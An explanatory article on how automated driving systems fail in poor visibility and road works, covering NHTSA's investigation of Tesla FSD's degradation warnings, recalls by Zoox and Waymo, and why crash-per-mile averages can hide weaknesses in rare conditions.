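Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla also introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This is a form of abstention in which the driver handles the difficult cases.

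The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into whether that system works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

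A system that fails to detect or track a vehicle ahead might still be able to detect that its cameras' view is poor, so failing to warn the driver is a separate fault. A prompt warning would give an attentive driver some chance to brake.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002). This is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

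NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests and describes the conditions at issue as glare, fog and airborne dust. Request 4 asks for all messages, technical reports and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had supplied earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's findings, and its title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

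Other requests could produce more useful evidence. NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how often the system missed real hazards. This is the usual trade-off in setting a threshold, since reducing reactions to false alarms may also reduce reactions to real hazards. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

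Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that a newer version of the degradation detection system might have affected three of them. NHTSA notes that Tesla began work on this version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla has said publicly that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare. Using the sensor's raw measurements could plausibly preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover light that fog had scattered or differences lost when the sensor reached its maximum. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the method or which cars had it.

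Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued publicly that using several kinds of sensor is riskier than relying on one, because conflicting data confuse the driving system. This account comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site. The article also says that Tesla developed a high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it made the overall signal noisier.

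The argument has some merit, because a crude rule for combining sensors can cause unnecessary braking or delay a response, and a coarse radar that often reports metal signs as obstacles may not be worth the trouble in clear weather. But it is weakest in fog, where a camera's report of a clear road is little evidence that the road is clear. Removing the radar also removes the conflict between the sensors without showing which was right. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying Electrek, reports that Musk himself wrote in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available.

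Tesla's public claims about FSD have been bolder than its argument for relying only on cameras. One post that NHTSA asked the company to justify said the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. By early December 2026, no published reply from Tesla or decision by NHTSA had been found, and 试驾备忘录 still treated the case as unresolved on 5 December.

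The investigation so far gives good evidence that FSD can fail in glare, fog and dust without adequate warning, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million cars, NHTSA would need to know how far FSD had driven in poor visibility. To compare that rate with human drivers', it would also need their crash rate in similar conditions. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

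### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says that heavy smoke hid the scene and that nobody had yet marked it off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. Nobody was hurt, and a remote worker guided the car back out. Firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes.

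Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles and released a software update on 15 July. It had found no similar events. The recall report describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes, so there was at least some weakness in recognition. But the report's field for the cause is blank, and it isn't clear whether the software missed the smoke, misclassified it as something harmless, or detected it but had no suitable rule for responding.

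Smoke is hard to recognise because it has no fixed outline. A thin cloud may be safe to drive through, while a thick one may hide a fire engine, so a system also has to judge what it can't see. Cones would have made the task easier by giving the system familiar objects with a clear meaning to recognise instead. A week before Zoox's recall, the top US road safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

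### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's self-driving cars have repeatedly had trouble with road works. They carry radar and lidar as well as cameras, but a car can locate every cone precisely and still not recognize that the row of cones closes a lane.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. The report attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

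The April events were therefore at least partly recognition failures, while the May events may have been planning failures. A car that correctly identifies a closed lane may still enter it if its software treats a slow lorry as the greater danger. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June to improve recognition and the way it ranks dangers. The update also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which is sensible because the software doesn't have to be sure.

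The update did not solve the problem. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". In a separate incident that contributed to the order, a Waymo car seemed to try to get past a police *traffic break*, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them.

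Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also suspended its freeway service in other states. The halt to freeway rides in California was its second there in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

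The department's published reasons don't show which stage failed in November. The cars may have missed the closure, or they may have detected it and entered anyway. The failure at the traffic break is just as unclear, because a car could recognise a police vehicle correctly without having a rule for what that vehicle was doing.

A different Waymo recall is a clearer example of a planning failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. Better recognition of water would not have fixed this, because the software had already detected the hazard.

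### Crashes per mile

These incidents don't show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also crash in fog and drive into road works. A fair comparison requires the number of crashes per mile for both. If a study found that a driverless fleet had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, the fleet would have 32 crashes over a distance in which people would have 100.

Such a result would depend on how comparable the crash data for human drivers and driverless cars are. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while companies that run driverless cars have to report their crashes to regulators, so comparing the two sets of reports directly will make driverless cars look worse than they are. Robotaxi companies also choose the roads and weather in which their cars operate, which can make the cars look better than they are. The study would therefore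 need data from human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions.

Like an average benchmark score, an average over all miles can hide a weakness in rare conditions. Suppose 1% of miles are foggy and human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, one of them in fog. A driverless fleet with ten times the human crash rate in fog would have 10 crashes there over the same distance. If it had 22 on the other 99% of miles, its total would be 32, still 68% fewer than the human total. The overall figure therefore can't rule out a much higher crash rate in fog. A count of crashes would also leave out the Waymo cars that entered the closure on Route 101, because they didn't hit anything.
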